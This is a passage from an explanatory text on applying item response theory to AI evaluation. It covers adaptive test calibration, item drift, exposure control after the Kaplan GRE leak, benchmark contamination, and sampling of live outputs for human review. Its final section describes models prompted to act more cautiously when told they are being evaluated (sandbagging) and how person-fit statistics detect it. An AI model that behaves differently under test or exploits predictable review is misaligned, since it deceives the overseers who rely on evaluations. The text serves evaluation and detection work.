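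She and Lin correct for this with a method called p-IRT, which comes from tinyBenchmarks. The program estimates the agent's ability from its answers, then fills in every unasked question with the predicted chance of a pass:

estimated pass rate = (passes observed + Σ P over unasked questions) / N,

where N is the number of questions in the bank. In the example, this gives (15 + 60 × 0.88 + 10 × 0.12) / 100, or 69%, which is correct.

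However, 54 of those 69 passes are predictions. Suppose an update raises the difficulty of the 60 easy questions from −1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The agent now passes only 73% of the easy questions, and its true pass rate falls to 60%. The adaptive test still uses only the 30 medium questions, and the agent still passes about 15 of them, so the estimate stays at 69%. A random sample would consist mostly of easy questions, so its pass rate would fall along with the true one.

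In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that adaptively chosen questions may not represent the full set, so the score needs a suitable correction. Another possible correction is to weight each answer by one divided by its question's chance of selection, so that rarely chosen questions count for more, but this works only if selection is partly random.

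### When an update changes the difficulties

Updating a model can make some test questions much harder for it and others much easier. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested older and newer versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, from 44.9% to 47.7%, but 306 questions became reliably easier and 254 became reliably harder. For half of the questions that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten shifted by at least nine. If a model's chance of passing a question falls from 95% to 5% while its ability stays the same, the question's difficulty has risen by 5.9 on the Rasch scale, nearly the entire usual range of −3 to 3.

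The new Qwen model did worse in law and better in physics, economics and psychology, while Llama 3.1 did worse in physics than Llama 3. The changes in the two families were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so a team could not use one model's drift to correct for another's. These were small models, and Qwen 3 was a new generation, so a routine prompt change may have a much smaller effect.

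The analytics agent also drifted, or at least varied. She and Lin tried to save time by reusing old verdicts. Under the strictest rule, they reused a verdict only if the question's result had been the same in every routine run of the past week, which was true of about 95 of the 519 questions. The estimated pass rate was still off by an average of 0.81 points, or about four questions. If the reused verdicts caused all of this error, at least four of those 95 questions had a different result in an average run.

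Drift is easy to confuse with a change in ability, because the Rasch model depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b. If every question became one unit harder for the new version, the results would look exactly as if its ability had fallen by one unit. Testers can therefore detect only whether some questions have drifted relative to others.

Psychometricians look for this with tests of differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. Here the groups are the agent's old and new versions. Suppose a team has 40 runs of each version and sorts the runs by their scores on the other questions. These are the results for a question about time zones.

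| Score on the other questions | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 12 of 30 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Higher | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All runs | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The question has become harder, although its overall pass rate has not changed. The new version is better at the other questions, so it should have passed this one more often. Among lower-scoring runs, the odds of a pass fell from 12:18 to 2:8, a factor of 2.67, and among higher-scoring runs they fell from 8:2 to 18:12, the same factor. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard check for DIF, pools such ratios across score groups. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the ratio is the change in difficulty, here about 0.98. But 80 runs are too few to be sure, because chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten.

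DIF can also indicate that a test measures several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. When the analysis matched models on a single refusal score, 13 items showed DIF. When it scored standard, contextual and copyright requests separately, only one did. Part of that drop may be artificial, because the separate scores are based on the same items and can absorb real differences between the developers. Still, an update that improves one skill and damages another could show up as drift in dozens of questions in a one-trait model, but as two changes in ability in a several-trait model.

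Some researchers doubt that any such adjustment is enough. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) argues that we can't assume a benchmark measures the same thing in models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. It accepts that benchmarks can still rank models.

### Anchor items

The usual remedy for drift is to repeat some questions, called anchor items, after each update to connect the old scale to the new one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the most stable quarter of its questions as anchors to put difficulties in English and other languages on one scale. Stable anchors are good for linking the scales, but testers need randomly chosen anchors to estimate how much the difficulty of the rest of the question bank has changed.

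In the earlier example, the adaptive test reports a pass rate of 69% when the true rate is 60%. The agent would pass about 60% of a random set of anchors, but the set must be large enough to distinguish that rate from 69%. In a large bank with the same mix of questions, about 120 anchors, four times as many questions as the adaptive test asked, would bring the standard error down to 4.5 points, half the nine-point gap.

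The average result can also hide drift. If as many anchor questions became easier as became harder, the agent would still pass them at the predicted rate overall. Testers should look for individual anchors with very improbable results, and ask those again before changing their difficulty values.

Unlike exam boards, AI developers can keep an old version of the test-taker and test it again. Li and colleagues use a similar advantage in ATLAS, where they calibrate a benchmark in parts and link the parts through the models, because every model has answered every question. Exam boards can seldom get everyone to answer every question. A developer could give new questions to both the old and new versions of an agent, which would place the questions on the old scale and show which ones the versions handle differently.

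### Systems stronger than the calibration group

A new system may be better than every system used for calibration. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from at most 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. In one set of trials, they used a random three-quarters of the models for calibration and the rest for testing. In another, they tested how the methods handle stronger new models by using the weakest half for calibration and the strongest 30% for testing.

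They included two simple baselines, both of which start with a random sample of questions. The first reports the percentage correct. The second uses ridge regression, fitted on the calibration models' results, to predict the full score from the results on the sampled questions. The table gives average errors in percentage points for these baselines and three other methods. The gp-IRT method blends p-IRT with a weighted average of answers to representative questions.

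| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, percentage correct | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, regression on a random sample beat both IRT methods. Choosing the best of 10,000 random samples only reduced the regression's error from 2.9 to 2.7. For stronger models, regression failed badly, and asking more questions hardly helped. The IRT methods did far better, but still slightly worse than the plain percentage.

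Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) beat the plain percentage for stronger models. It predicts the result on every question from the calibration models' results, then uses the predictions only to judge whether the random sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 questions drawn from 500. The predictions average 62% for those 50 and 66% for the other 450, so the sample was probably a little hard, and the estimate rises to 60 + 0.9 × (66 − 62), or 63.6%. If all the predictions were ten points too high, the estimate would stay the same because the difference between the two averages would not change. However, AIPW gains little when the predictions are poor. With 200 questions, its advantage over the plain percentage had almost disappeared.

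Bowyer and colleagues also found that AIPW worked best for stronger models, although their own method did better for models like those in the calibration group. They advise against using their selected questions on much stronger or weaker models, which might pass or fail all of them.

None of the 11 methods used previous answers to choose each question, so the study tested the prediction step but not adaptive selection. Adaptive selection also has trouble with strong systems because hard questions are scarce, which is why o1's test on the medical exam bank was so long. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating harder prompts when a model falls outside the calibrated range and adding them to the existing scale. For human oversight, each new prompt would need its own verdicts.

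Truong and colleagues, who favour IRT and adaptive testing, concede much of Zhang and colleagues' point, though they do not respond to it directly. They write that current adaptive methods assume a well-calibrated question bank and a correct statistical model, and that both assumptions may fail for systems with unfamiliar patterns of error. They call more robust selection an open problem. Yet they consider predicting missing results for known systems on known questions largely solved, and cite work on 172 language models that recovered benchmark scores to within 2% from 1–18% of the questions. These positions are compatible, because most of the disagreement is about how often a new system will resemble the old ones.

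She and Lin provide some evidence that it often will. They applied the fixed subset, without recalibrating, to 299 runs of five other families of agents that used different tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection. The advantage varied between families, and She and Lin did not try the adaptive tests on these agents.

### When recalibration pays for itself

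She and Lin advise recalibrating after any material change to an agent's models, prompts or tools, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also recommend occasional full runs to check the short test. Their automated grader makes this practical. If people had to mark the answers, recalibration would take reviewers' time away from testing.

Suppose calibration takes C verdicts, each selected test takes k, and a random test of equal accuracy takes r. After n tests, selection has saved n(r − k) verdicts, so it pays only if

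n > C / (r − k).

The several-trait adaptive test needed 100 questions where random selection needed about 180, so it saved about 80 per run. Its calibration used 287 runs of up to 519 questions, or nearly 149,000 verdicts. The test would have to be run about 1,860 times to save that many verdicts, which would take five and a half months at the company's pace of 11 runs a day. If the agent changed materially within that time, the count of runs would start over.

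Calibration can use far fewer runs if a rough ordering by difficulty is enough. When She and Lin rebuilt the fixed subset from only the 14 runs on the last day of the calibration period, its error with 200 questions was 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 when they used all 287 runs. They suggest that the agent was already mature and changed little from day to day. Those 14 runs contain up to 7,266 verdicts. The 200 questions did as well as about 260 random ones, which saves about 60 verdicts per test, so it would take about 120 tests to save as many verdicts as the calibration used. This company runs that many tests in 11 days, but a team that tests once a month would need ten years. An adaptive test that measures several traits would probably need more than 14 runs, because small calibration samples exaggerate discrimination.

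By the same formula, selecting questions saves verdicts only while calibration uses less than 1 − k/r of the verdicts that random testing would have needed. This limit is 44% for the several-trait test and 23% for the 200-question fixed subset. A team that expects to run 50 tests before the next big update would need 9,000 verdicts with random samples of 180. Adaptive tests of 100 questions would use 5,000, leaving 4,000 for calibration, which is enough for fewer than eight full runs. Adding 40 random anchors to every test would use half of those 4,000 verdicts, although the anchor answers would also improve the score.

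For a team in this position, random sampling is the better choice unless an AI judge can supply most of the calibration verdicts. The team could still use the old difficulties to sort the question bank into bands of equal size, then draw the same number of questions at random from each. This sample will be better balanced than a purely random one if the difficulties still hold, and about as accurate if they have drifted. Either way, the pass rate will be an unbiased estimate for the whole bank. The company's fixed subset lacks this protection against drift, because it uses the same middle question from each band every time.

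## The leaked questions of the computerized GRE and the control of item exposure

Test-takers can also learn the questions in advance when a test uses the same ones every time. Adaptive tests give each person a different selection, but in 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan showed that this protected the computerized Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for American graduate schools, much less than its makers had promised.

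### How Kaplan rebuilt the questions from memory

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) launched the adaptive GRE in November 1993. It was about half as long as the paper version, and candidates could take it on almost any day of the year. The same questions therefore had to be used for months, which ETS knew was a risk. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*, by ETS researcher Stocking (1993), discussed two ways to limit how often each question appears and extended one of them. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardized tests, cites court documents in which two ETS developers warned that a group might memorise parts of the question pool and combine them.

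The judge in the later lawsuit, Motz (1997), gives the fullest account in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. In May 1994 ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools of questions at once, but it used a single pool until the end of September and a second one from October. Kaplan's employees took the test in three waves.

| When they took the test | Employees | Pool they saw |
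|---|---|---|
| August 1994 or soon after | 4 | First |
| 28 October to 15 November | 3 | Second |
| Late November and early December | 15 | Second |

Jose Ferreira, Kaplan's GRE director, compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use from what the employees remembered. ETS received the list on 10 December. After Kaplan and ETS met on 12 December, two more employees took the test and saw the same questions. ETS suspended the test for the last week of December. From February to August 1995 it offered the test for only two or three weeks a month, and it began to rotate several pools of questions.

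Newspapers gave different figures, partly because they counted different things. Deseret News and the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported about 20 test-takers, while Motz counted 22. Only 18 of those 22 had seen the second pool, so those 18 produced most or all of the list of 200 questions. The Los Angeles Times also reported that Kaplan had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, and the Daily Bruin (1995) put it at 75%. These are Kaplan's own estimates. If they were right, the pool held roughly 250 to 290 questions.

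The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports a Kaplan spokeswoman's claim that anyone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions the second time. An ETS spokesman replied that the question pools were too large for anyone to have cheated by memorising them. According to FairTest, the president of ETS later conceded under oath that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

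ETS sued Kaplan in January 1995, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, but the docket number on Motz's opinion, JFM-94-3644, points to 1994. In June 1997 Motz dismissed the claims of fraud, breach of contract and unauthorised computer access, and left the copyright claim for trial. The companies settled in January 1998. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

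Kaplan said it never had evidence of any student cheating. Ferreira had told reporters that there was no organised plan and that any student could have done the same, but Motz thought this might be misleading, given the scale of the operation. The case therefore proves what an organised group could do but provides little evidence of what students were doing. Real cheating came later, on another adaptive test, the GMAT for business schools. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008) describes a website, Scoretop, that sold access to questions, including some still in use, for $30 a month.

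### Why a few questions do most of the work

An item's exposure rate is the share of test sessions in which it appears. If every session starts from the same estimate of ability and the program always picks the item with the most Fisher information, every session starts with the same item, which has an exposure rate of 100%. The next item depends on whether the previous answers were right or wrong, so there are at most two possible second items and four possible third items. Even if thousands of people take the test, their first three questions all come from the same set of at most seven items.

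Small differences in item quality also have large effects on how often items are used. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 gives only 15% more information than an equally difficult item with a discrimination of 1.4, but the program will always choose the better one first, so the other may hardly ever appear.

*Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (Su, Choe and Chang, 2025) simulated 100 tests at each of 13 ability levels on several questionnaires. On a 120-item questionnaire, the usual rule for selecting items used only 8 different items when the tests had five questions, and 25 when they had 20. *CATs* (Wainer, 2000), an ETS statistician's essay on the first decade of adaptive tests, reports that in large testing programmes, too, 15% to 20% of the items commonly supplied more than half of the questions people saw.

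Uneven use makes it easier for one test-taker to help another. Take a bank of 300 items and a test of 30. With even use, each item has an exposure rate of 10%. With uneven use, let 60 popular items supply half of each test, which gives them an exposure rate of 25% and the other 240 items a rate of 6.25%. If earlier test-takers remember everything and pass it on, the next person will recognise this share of the test on average:

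| Earlier test-takers who share their questions | Even use | Uneven use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 19% | 28% |
| 5 | 41% | 52% |
| 18 | 85% | 84% |

Using the questions equally often gives some protection against a friend or two passing on what they saw, but none against 18 organised people, who would see most of the bank either way. The calculation treats the sessions as unrelated, but people of similar ability get similar questions, so the questions Kaplan's employees saw probably overlapped more than it predicts.

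Enlarging the item bank adds less security when the selection rule prefers the best items, because most of the new items go unused. If the program used 3,000 items evenly, 18 memorisers would cover only about 17% of the next test. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that under the controls of the time, a bank had to grow exponentially for its security to rise linearly. For example, if going from 300 to 600 items raises security by some amount, the next equal gain takes another 600 items, and the one after that takes 1,200. Someone has to write and calibrate all these items, so testers also need to change how the program selects them.

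### Four ways to spread the questions

The simplest remedy is to choose at random among the best few items. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes an early version in which the program draws the first question from the five most informative items, the second from the best four, and so on, until from the fifth question onward it picks the single best item. The first question then has an exposure rate of 20% instead of 100%. Other versions draw from a group of the same size throughout the test.

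Random choice among the best items is easy to program but doesn't guarantee a limit on exposure, because an item that is often among the best can still appear too often. The adaptive benchmark ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items. Li and colleagues report average exposure rates below 12%, but the average over a whole bank is the test length divided by the bank size, whatever the selection rule. The overlap between tests shows overuse better. Two models had between 13% and 24% of their items in common, depending on the benchmark. On HellaSwag, ATLAS used about 41 of 5,600 items at its strictest setting, and two purely random selections of that size would share less than 1% on average.

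Su and colleagues selected each item at random from all those remaining, giving higher probabilities to the items expected to reduce uncertainty most. This method used all or nearly all the items. In ten-question tests drawn from a 50-item questionnaire, the error in the ability estimates was 0.95 for both this method and the usual rule. The method lost more accuracy in very short tests.

#### Sympson–Hetter

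The Sympson–Hetter method, which two researchers proposed in 1985, sets a cap on each item's exposure rate. It separates selecting an item from administering it, which means actually putting it to the test-taker:

P(administered) = P(administered | selected) × P(selected).

The tester controls the middle term, a number k between 0 and 1 for each item. Suppose the program selects an item in 40% of sessions and the cap is 20%. Then k must be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the test-taker sees the item in half of the sessions in which the program selects it. When the program selects the item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.5 or less, it shows the item. Otherwise it sets the item aside for the rest of the session and moves to the next best one.

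Those refusals cause other items to be selected more often. In the example below, item B is always the next choice after A, and C is always the next choice after B. The cap is 20%, and every k starts at 1.

| Simulation | A selected | B selected | C selected | Change made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 15% | 10% | k for A falls to 0.50 |
| Second | 40% | 35% | 10% | k for B falls to 0.57 |
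| Third | 40% | 35% | 25% | k for C falls to 0.80 |
| Fourth | 40% | 35% | 25% | None |

B did not appear to need a cap in the first simulation. But when the program refused A in 20% of sessions, B replaced it in those sessions and B's selection rate rose to 35%. Capping B then pushed C over the limit. In a real item bank, each replacement also changes the answers, the ability estimate and the items that follow. Because the selection rates and the k settings depend on each other, testers simulate thousands of sessions, adjust every k and repeat until the rates settle.

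Georgiadou and colleagues note that testers have to repeat this whenever they add or remove items, or when the population of test-takers changes much. A cap on the overall rate can also hide heavy use within one group. For example, an item that appears in 20% of sessions may go to every test-taker in the top fifth. Some later versions therefore set a separate cap for each level of ability, which takes still more simulation.

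#### Saving the best items for later

Another method, a-stratification, sorts the bank into layers by the discrimination parameter a. The program starts with the least discriminating layer and moves up as the test goes on, choosing within each layer the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

This loses less information than it seems to, because a highly discriminating item is informative only near its own difficulty. Two items of difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.8, illustrate this.

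| True ability | Information, a = 2 | Information, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Early in a test, the estimate may easily be off by 2, which would waste the sharp item. Later, when the estimate is close, the sharp item gives six times as much information as the weaker one.

The method spreads use across the layers but doesn't limit the use of any single item. Also, if the hard items in the bank are mostly the sharp ones, the early layers will have few hard questions for strong test-takers. Testers have added Sympson–Hetter caps to address the first problem and balanced the difficulties in each layer to address the second. Georgiadou and colleagues review simulations with conflicting results on how well the basic version works.

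#### Random ineligibility

van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, moved the lottery to before the session. For each item, the program decides at random whether this test-taker may see it at all. It then selects the best items from those that remain, while respecting any rules about content. After each session it updates the chance that an item is eligible. When the content rules leave enough items to choose from, the update is approximately

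new chance = cap × current chance / current exposure rate,

with a maximum of 1. An item that is always eligible and appears in 40% of sessions, under a cap of 20%, gets a new chance of 0.20 × 1 / 0.40 = 0.5. If its rivals become ineligible and its exposure rate then settles at 25%, its chance falls again, to 0.20 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.4. The corrections that Sympson–Hetter needs simulations to find happen here during live testing. A tester can also remove a leaked item at once, and the other items adjust.

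Van der Linden and Veldkamp tried this on a bank from the Law School Admission Test, with 10,000 simulated test-takers answering 50 questions each. They counted each passage with its questions as one unit, which gave 353 units. Without control, 38 units exceeded the 25% cap, and the average exposure rate of those 38 was 70%. With control, no unit went more than one percentage point over the cap. The error in the ability estimates hardly changed, since a good bank usually has another item almost as informative as the one the program must skip.

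The exposure rates were stable after about 1,000 test-takers. An AI team may have only a few dozen systems to test, so it would have to simulate the rest, which is practical if its item values are sound.

### A 1% cap in 100,000 simulated sessions

Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, aimed for a much stricter cap on the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam. Each session in their simulation had 18 questions that asked whether a word was real and nine that asked for a missing word in a passage. The program sampled each item with a probability proportional to

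w × rᵝ,

where r is the item's expected information, w is a Sympson–Hetter weight that holds back popular items, and β sets how strongly the program prefers informative ones. When β is 0 and the weights are equal, selection is completely random. As β grows, the program comes ever closer to taking the single best item.

S2A3 also introduces new items without a separate pilot. A statistical model predicts an item's difficulty and discrimination from its text, with a margin of uncertainty. For each selection, the program draws a possible value from within that margin, a technique known as Thompson sampling. An item with an estimated discrimination of 1 might be drawn as 1.6, which makes it look about two and a half times as informative, so the program selects it and uses the answers to refine its estimates. Until those estimates are well established, answers to the item count for less in the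 score.

In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target of 1%, the highest exposure rates were between 1.09% and 1.24%. A 1% rate would be 1,000 uses, but the most popular item was used up to 1,240 times, which is too large an excess to be chance. The method therefore enforces the cap only approximately. Within any single band of ability, the highest rate was just under 6%, below the target of 10%.

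The accuracy figures compare S2A3 with a version that used fixed estimates of the item values instead of Thompson sampling. In "joint" scoring, answers to one type of question also affect the estimate for the other.

| Scoring and question type | Correlation with true ability, S2A3 | Fixed estimates | Typical error, S2A3 | Fixed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, real words | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.556 | 0.559 |
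| Separate, missing words | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.463 | 0.458 |
| Joint, real words | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Joint, missing words | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.432 | 0.430 |

Trying out uncertain items did almost no harm. The table does not show how much harm the 1% cap did, though, because both versions had the same exposure control. The law school simulation is better evidence on that question, but its cap was 25 times looser.

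A strict cap also requires a large bank. The items' exposure rates add up to the length of the test, so a test of n questions with a cap of c needs at least n/c items. A test of 30 safety prompts with a 1% cap would need a bank of at least 3,000. With a bank of only 200, no method could keep every exposure rate below 15%.

### When test prompts reach the training data

Human test-takers remember only some of the questions, but an AI developer that runs a test on its own servers receives the full text of every prompt, and may log it and later train on it, even by accident. A low exposure rate therefore only delays the leak. After m tests, the chance that the developer has received an item with exposure rate r is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. With a 20% cap, the chance for an item at the cap is 99% after 20 tests. With a 1% cap, it is 18% after 20 tests but more than 99% after 574, the number of runs that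 She and Lin recorded for their analytics agent in 52 days. AI testers should therefore count the total uses of each prompt and retire it at a preset number, an option that van der Linden and Veldkamp also suggest for exams.

Public test questions have reached training data. SWE-bench Verified was a leading benchmark of programming tasks taken from public software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Faulty tests made this problem worse. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that had seen the expected fix could pass such a test when an equally good programmer who had not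 seen it would fail.

Leaks may matter less for rankings than for scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treated a leaked question as a case of differential item functioning, because it is easier for models that have seen it than for equally able models that have not. They measured the gap between accuracy on original questions and accuracy on paraphrases of them. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, the leak widened this gap by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Yet when Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by the original questions and then by the paraphrases, the two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. All 47 were open models from the Llama 3 generation or earlier.

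Their measure would miss any advantage that carries over to a paraphrase, and Singh (2026) found in *LeakScale* that nearly all of the advantage can carry over. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that a model could learn only in training. Singh then trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language.

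| Form of the task | Average gain from exposure |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 points |
| Paraphrase | 6.3 points |
| Same task with a restructured database or data format | 4.1 points |

Comparing originals with paraphrases would have shown almost no difference here. Singh leaked a fact rather than the wording of a question, which makes transfer to a paraphrase more likely. The objection is also weaker against Xiao and Cheng, who repeated their ranking with newly written questions and still got a correlation of 0.972. But a team that rewords its leaked prompts should not assume that the leak no longer affects its results.

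Stable rankings are also little help to an overseer who has to decide whether a system meets a fixed standard. If a leak adds ten points, a system that handles 82% of prompts safely will score 92% and clear a 90% pass mark. Comparisons between an old and a new version of a system are unreliable too. Only the new version was exposed to the leaked prompts, so the effect of the leak will look like an improvement.

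Adaptive selection can make the damage worse, because the items it uses most are the most likely to leak. If the 60 popular items in the earlier bank of 300 have leaked, they make up 20% of a random test but half of an adaptive one. A system that would pass half of the questions without the leak, but now passes every leaked one, scores 60% on the random test and 75% on the adaptive one. If all the items have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty equal to the system's true ability, the random test overstates that ability by 0.27 and the adaptive test by 0.73. The standard error of such a 30-question test would be 0.24, a third of the adaptive test's actual error, and would not reveal the problem.

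Testers can check for leaks by holding back a random half of the bank from the start. If the system later does better on the half in use than on the held-back half, a leak is a likely cause, because the two halves began with about the same difficulty. Detecting a ten-point gap reliably takes around 300 verdicts on each half. Once the developer has received the held-back prompts, they can't be used for this comparison again, so each check uses up prompts as well as reviewers' time.

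### Coverage of real outputs needs a minimum rate

Exposure caps protect questions that testers want to use again. Much of AI oversight concerns live outputs, which occur once and don't need to be kept secret. The greater danger there is that a selection rule never sends some kinds of output to a human reviewer, and a cap does not prevent this.

Psychometricians call this problem underexposure. Georgiadou and colleagues describe a simulation in which Sympson–Hetter kept items within the maximum exposure rate but made very poor use of the bank. Another rule stayed within the maximum and used every set of questions. It combined a cap with a random element that weakened as the test went on. Sharpnack and colleagues monitor underexposure by tracking the share of items that appear in fewer than 0.1% of sessions. For an exam board, underexposure mostly wastes the money spent on writing questions,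 but an overseer who neglects part of a system's output may miss a serious fault for months.

An assistant might give 10,000 answers a week, 1,000 of them about medication, to be checked by a team that can review 400. If the selection rule scores other topics as more informative, it may send the team no medication answers. If 2% of the medication answers are dangerous and the team must review at least 1% of them, it reads ten a week at random and has an 18% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer in a given week, or 87% over ten weeks. With a 5% minimum, it reads 50 a week and has a 64% chance in the first week.

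A minimum of 5% for everything would take 500 reviews, more than the team can do. The team could instead set minimums of 5% for medication and 1% for the other 9,000 answers. That would take 140 reviews and leave 260 for answers the selection rule picks. The team may also want a maximum for each topic, so that one confusing but harmless topic does not use up all 260.

The minimum review rate also lets the team estimate an overall error rate by giving more weight to rarely reviewed answers, as with rarely chosen test questions. A reviewed answer that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 answers, so finding one dangerous answer of this kind changes the estimate a lot. No weighting can account for answers that had no chance of review. The weighting works only if the team selects answers at random within each topic, which also makes the checks harder for a system to anticipate.

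## Models that behave differently under test, and reviewers whose choices can be predicted

A system that can tell when people are testing it may behave better than usual. Sandbagging means behaving differently under test to distort the result. The word often refers to a model hiding a dangerous skill, but a model can also act more cautiously during a test and so look safer than it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the item values from their calibration of safety benchmarks to see whether an auditor could detect this false caution.

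The researchers gave models 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. The prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In "uniform" runs, this instruction applied to every request. In "targeted" runs, it applied only to the category of harm that the model handled worst, and in "triggered" runs, only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers also tried framing the instruction as a plain order, a persona and an incentive.

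The auditor's first check used only the difficulty and discrimination of the requests. The auditor did not know which runs contained the special instruction and had no record of how the suspect model normally behaved.

### An improbable pattern of answers

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable one test-taker's pattern of answers is under the fitted statistical model. An AI model can have an ordinary overall score but an improbable pattern if, for example, it refuses subtle requests that most models comply with and complies with blatant ones that most models refuse.

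The statistic in these audits, l_z, starts from the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern. If x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the predicted chance of a pass at the model's estimated ability, then

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)].

Long tests have lower values of l than short ones whatever the test-taker does, so l_z subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation:

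E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

l_z = (l − E) / √V.

A value near 0 is typical, and a large negative value means that the pattern is improbable.

Suppose a language model of ability 0 is given six requests, each with a discrimination of 1, and with difficulties of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Its chances of passing them are 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, so E = −2.28 and √V = 1.43. Here are three ways it could pass half of the requests.

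| Difficulties of the requests passed | Probability of the pattern | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1 | 0.38 | −0.98 | 0.91 |
| −3, −2, 1 | 0.05 | −2.98 | −0.49 |
| −2, −1, 3 | 0.0009 | −6.98 | −3.29 |

All three patterns have a score of 50%, and they give the same ability estimate because the requests discriminate equally. But in the last row, the language model failed the easiest request and passed the hardest, which makes that pattern about 400 times less probable than the one in the first row.

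In theory, l_z follows a standard normal distribution, in which 10% of values fall below −1.28. According to *Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics*, this fails in practice because tests have a limited number of items and the tester has to estimate ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore based their cutoff on 171 models without the special instruction. A tenth of these had an l_z of −0.87 or less, so a cutoff of −0.87 has a false-positive rate of 10%. The theoretical cutoff of −1.28 would have flagged fewer models, both with and without the instruction.

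### What person-fit and past ability caught

The table shows how many sandbagging runs fell below the cutoff.

| Where the model was more cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category (targeted) | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| On a trigger (triggered) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request (uniform) | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

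Person-fit did well when the caution was selective. It detected 28 of 31 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. With the plain instruction, a random 100 of the 196 requests worked about as well as the full set, catching all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform ones.

Uniform caution mostly escapes detection because it looks like higher ability. In the uniform runs, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69. For a model that starts at 0, that rise would increase the chance of passing a request of difficulty −1 from 0.73 to 0.94, and one of difficulty 1 from 0.27 to 0.67. The model would still be more likely to pass the easier request, so its pattern of results would look normal.

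An auditor who has an older ability estimate can check whether the estimate has risen. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 items and flagged any change larger than the smallest gap a test of this length can resolve. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that person-fit had missed. It would be a poor check for selective caution, which raised estimated ability by only about 0.24 to 0.35. Together, this check and person-fit caught 94–97% of the runs of each type.

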